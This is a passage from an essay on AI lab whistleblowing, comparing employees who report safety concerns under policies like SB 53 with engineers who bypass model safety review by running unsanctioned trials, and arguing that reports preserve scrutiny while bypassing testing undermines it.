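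An anonymous survey could do better, but only if enough people answered. Suppose a lab surveys 1,000 employees, 100 reply and 60 of those say they distrust the hotline. The true share who distrust it could be anywhere from 6%, if everyone who didn't reply trusts the hotline, to 96%, if none of them do. The survey should also ask separately whether employees know about the hotline and whether they trust it, because better training can help someone who has never heard of it but won't reassure someone who has watched a colleague lose a job after using it.

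Small changes in colleagues' willingness to report would considerably change the chance that someone reports an unsanctioned trial. If five colleagues know about a trial and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. If a well-publicised dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 23%. Korbak and colleagues warn of this kind of effect, saying that their firing has made former colleagues afraid to speak, though they can know this only from those who still talk to them.

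Publishing a whistleblowing policy would let employees and outsiders examine the reporting channel before anyone needs it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full policy. Other companies may have followed since. People can hold a company to a published policy, but publication is not enough to create trust, since the October 2026 dispute arose at OpenAI.

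### Is a whistleblower another kind of rule-breaker?

A lab manager might object that the analyst and the engineer in the earlier hypothetical case both break company rules because they trust their own judgment, and that both may be mistaken. The engineer believes the reviewers are wrong and runs the model anyway, while the analyst believes the managers are wrong and takes confidential information to an outsider. On this view, a lab that excuses one has no principled reason to punish the other.

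The comparison is right about the rules and about the chance of error. Blake Lemoine was sincere when he published LaMDA's transcripts, but most experts thought he was wrong. A mistaken report can also damage an innocent manager's career, so whistleblowers don't bear all the risk. If they reveal how a lab's security works or how to build a dangerous model, they could put the public at risk too.

Usually, though, whistleblowers bear much of the risk themselves, while insiders who bypass testing put most of it on other people. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his wealth to speak. Levandowski kept his job, while Isaac Taylor needed several operations and a stranger's car spun across a freeway. In the worked example, the engineer who stood to gain $50,000 bore only 2% of the expected damage. A careful whistleblower can also limit the harm by sending only the relevant facts to an official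 who must keep them confidential. It is harder for an engineer to limit the harm from a model that nobody has reviewed, because the engineer doesn't yet know what that harm might be.

The two acts also have opposite effects on scrutiny. A report lets someone else examine what happened and reject the report if they disagree. An unsanctioned trial takes a decision away from its reviewers, and if the engineer hides the failed runs, they are also less able to judge the system. This difference depends on how people behave, not on what they call themselves. Someone who leaks selected documents and destroys the rest also makes scrutiny harder. An engineer who breaks a test's limits but logs every run and reports the breach that evening does less damage to the review than one who keeps quiet, though the people exposed to the trial still had no say in it.

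The hardest case is an employee who runs an unsanctioned trial to prove that a model is dangerous. Suppose a safety researcher thinks the reviewers have missed a serious flaw and demonstrates it on a version not cleared for testing. The trial could itself cause the harm the researcher is warning about, and the researcher has avoided having it reviewed. SB 53 would protect an eligible researcher's report of a catastrophic danger, but it does not authorize the test. The researcher should normally report the suspicion and ask for an approved test. If the reviewers refuse, the researcher can report the refusal to the board or the Attorney General without running the test.

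SB 53 protects people whose reports are reasonable but mistaken, and it should, because employees who had to be certain would usually wait until it was too late. The engineer can't claim the same allowance for bypassing testing. A mistaken report leads to an unnecessary investigation, in which somebody else can discover the mistake. The engineer's belief that the model was ready may have been just as reasonable, but the reviewers had not finished checking it.
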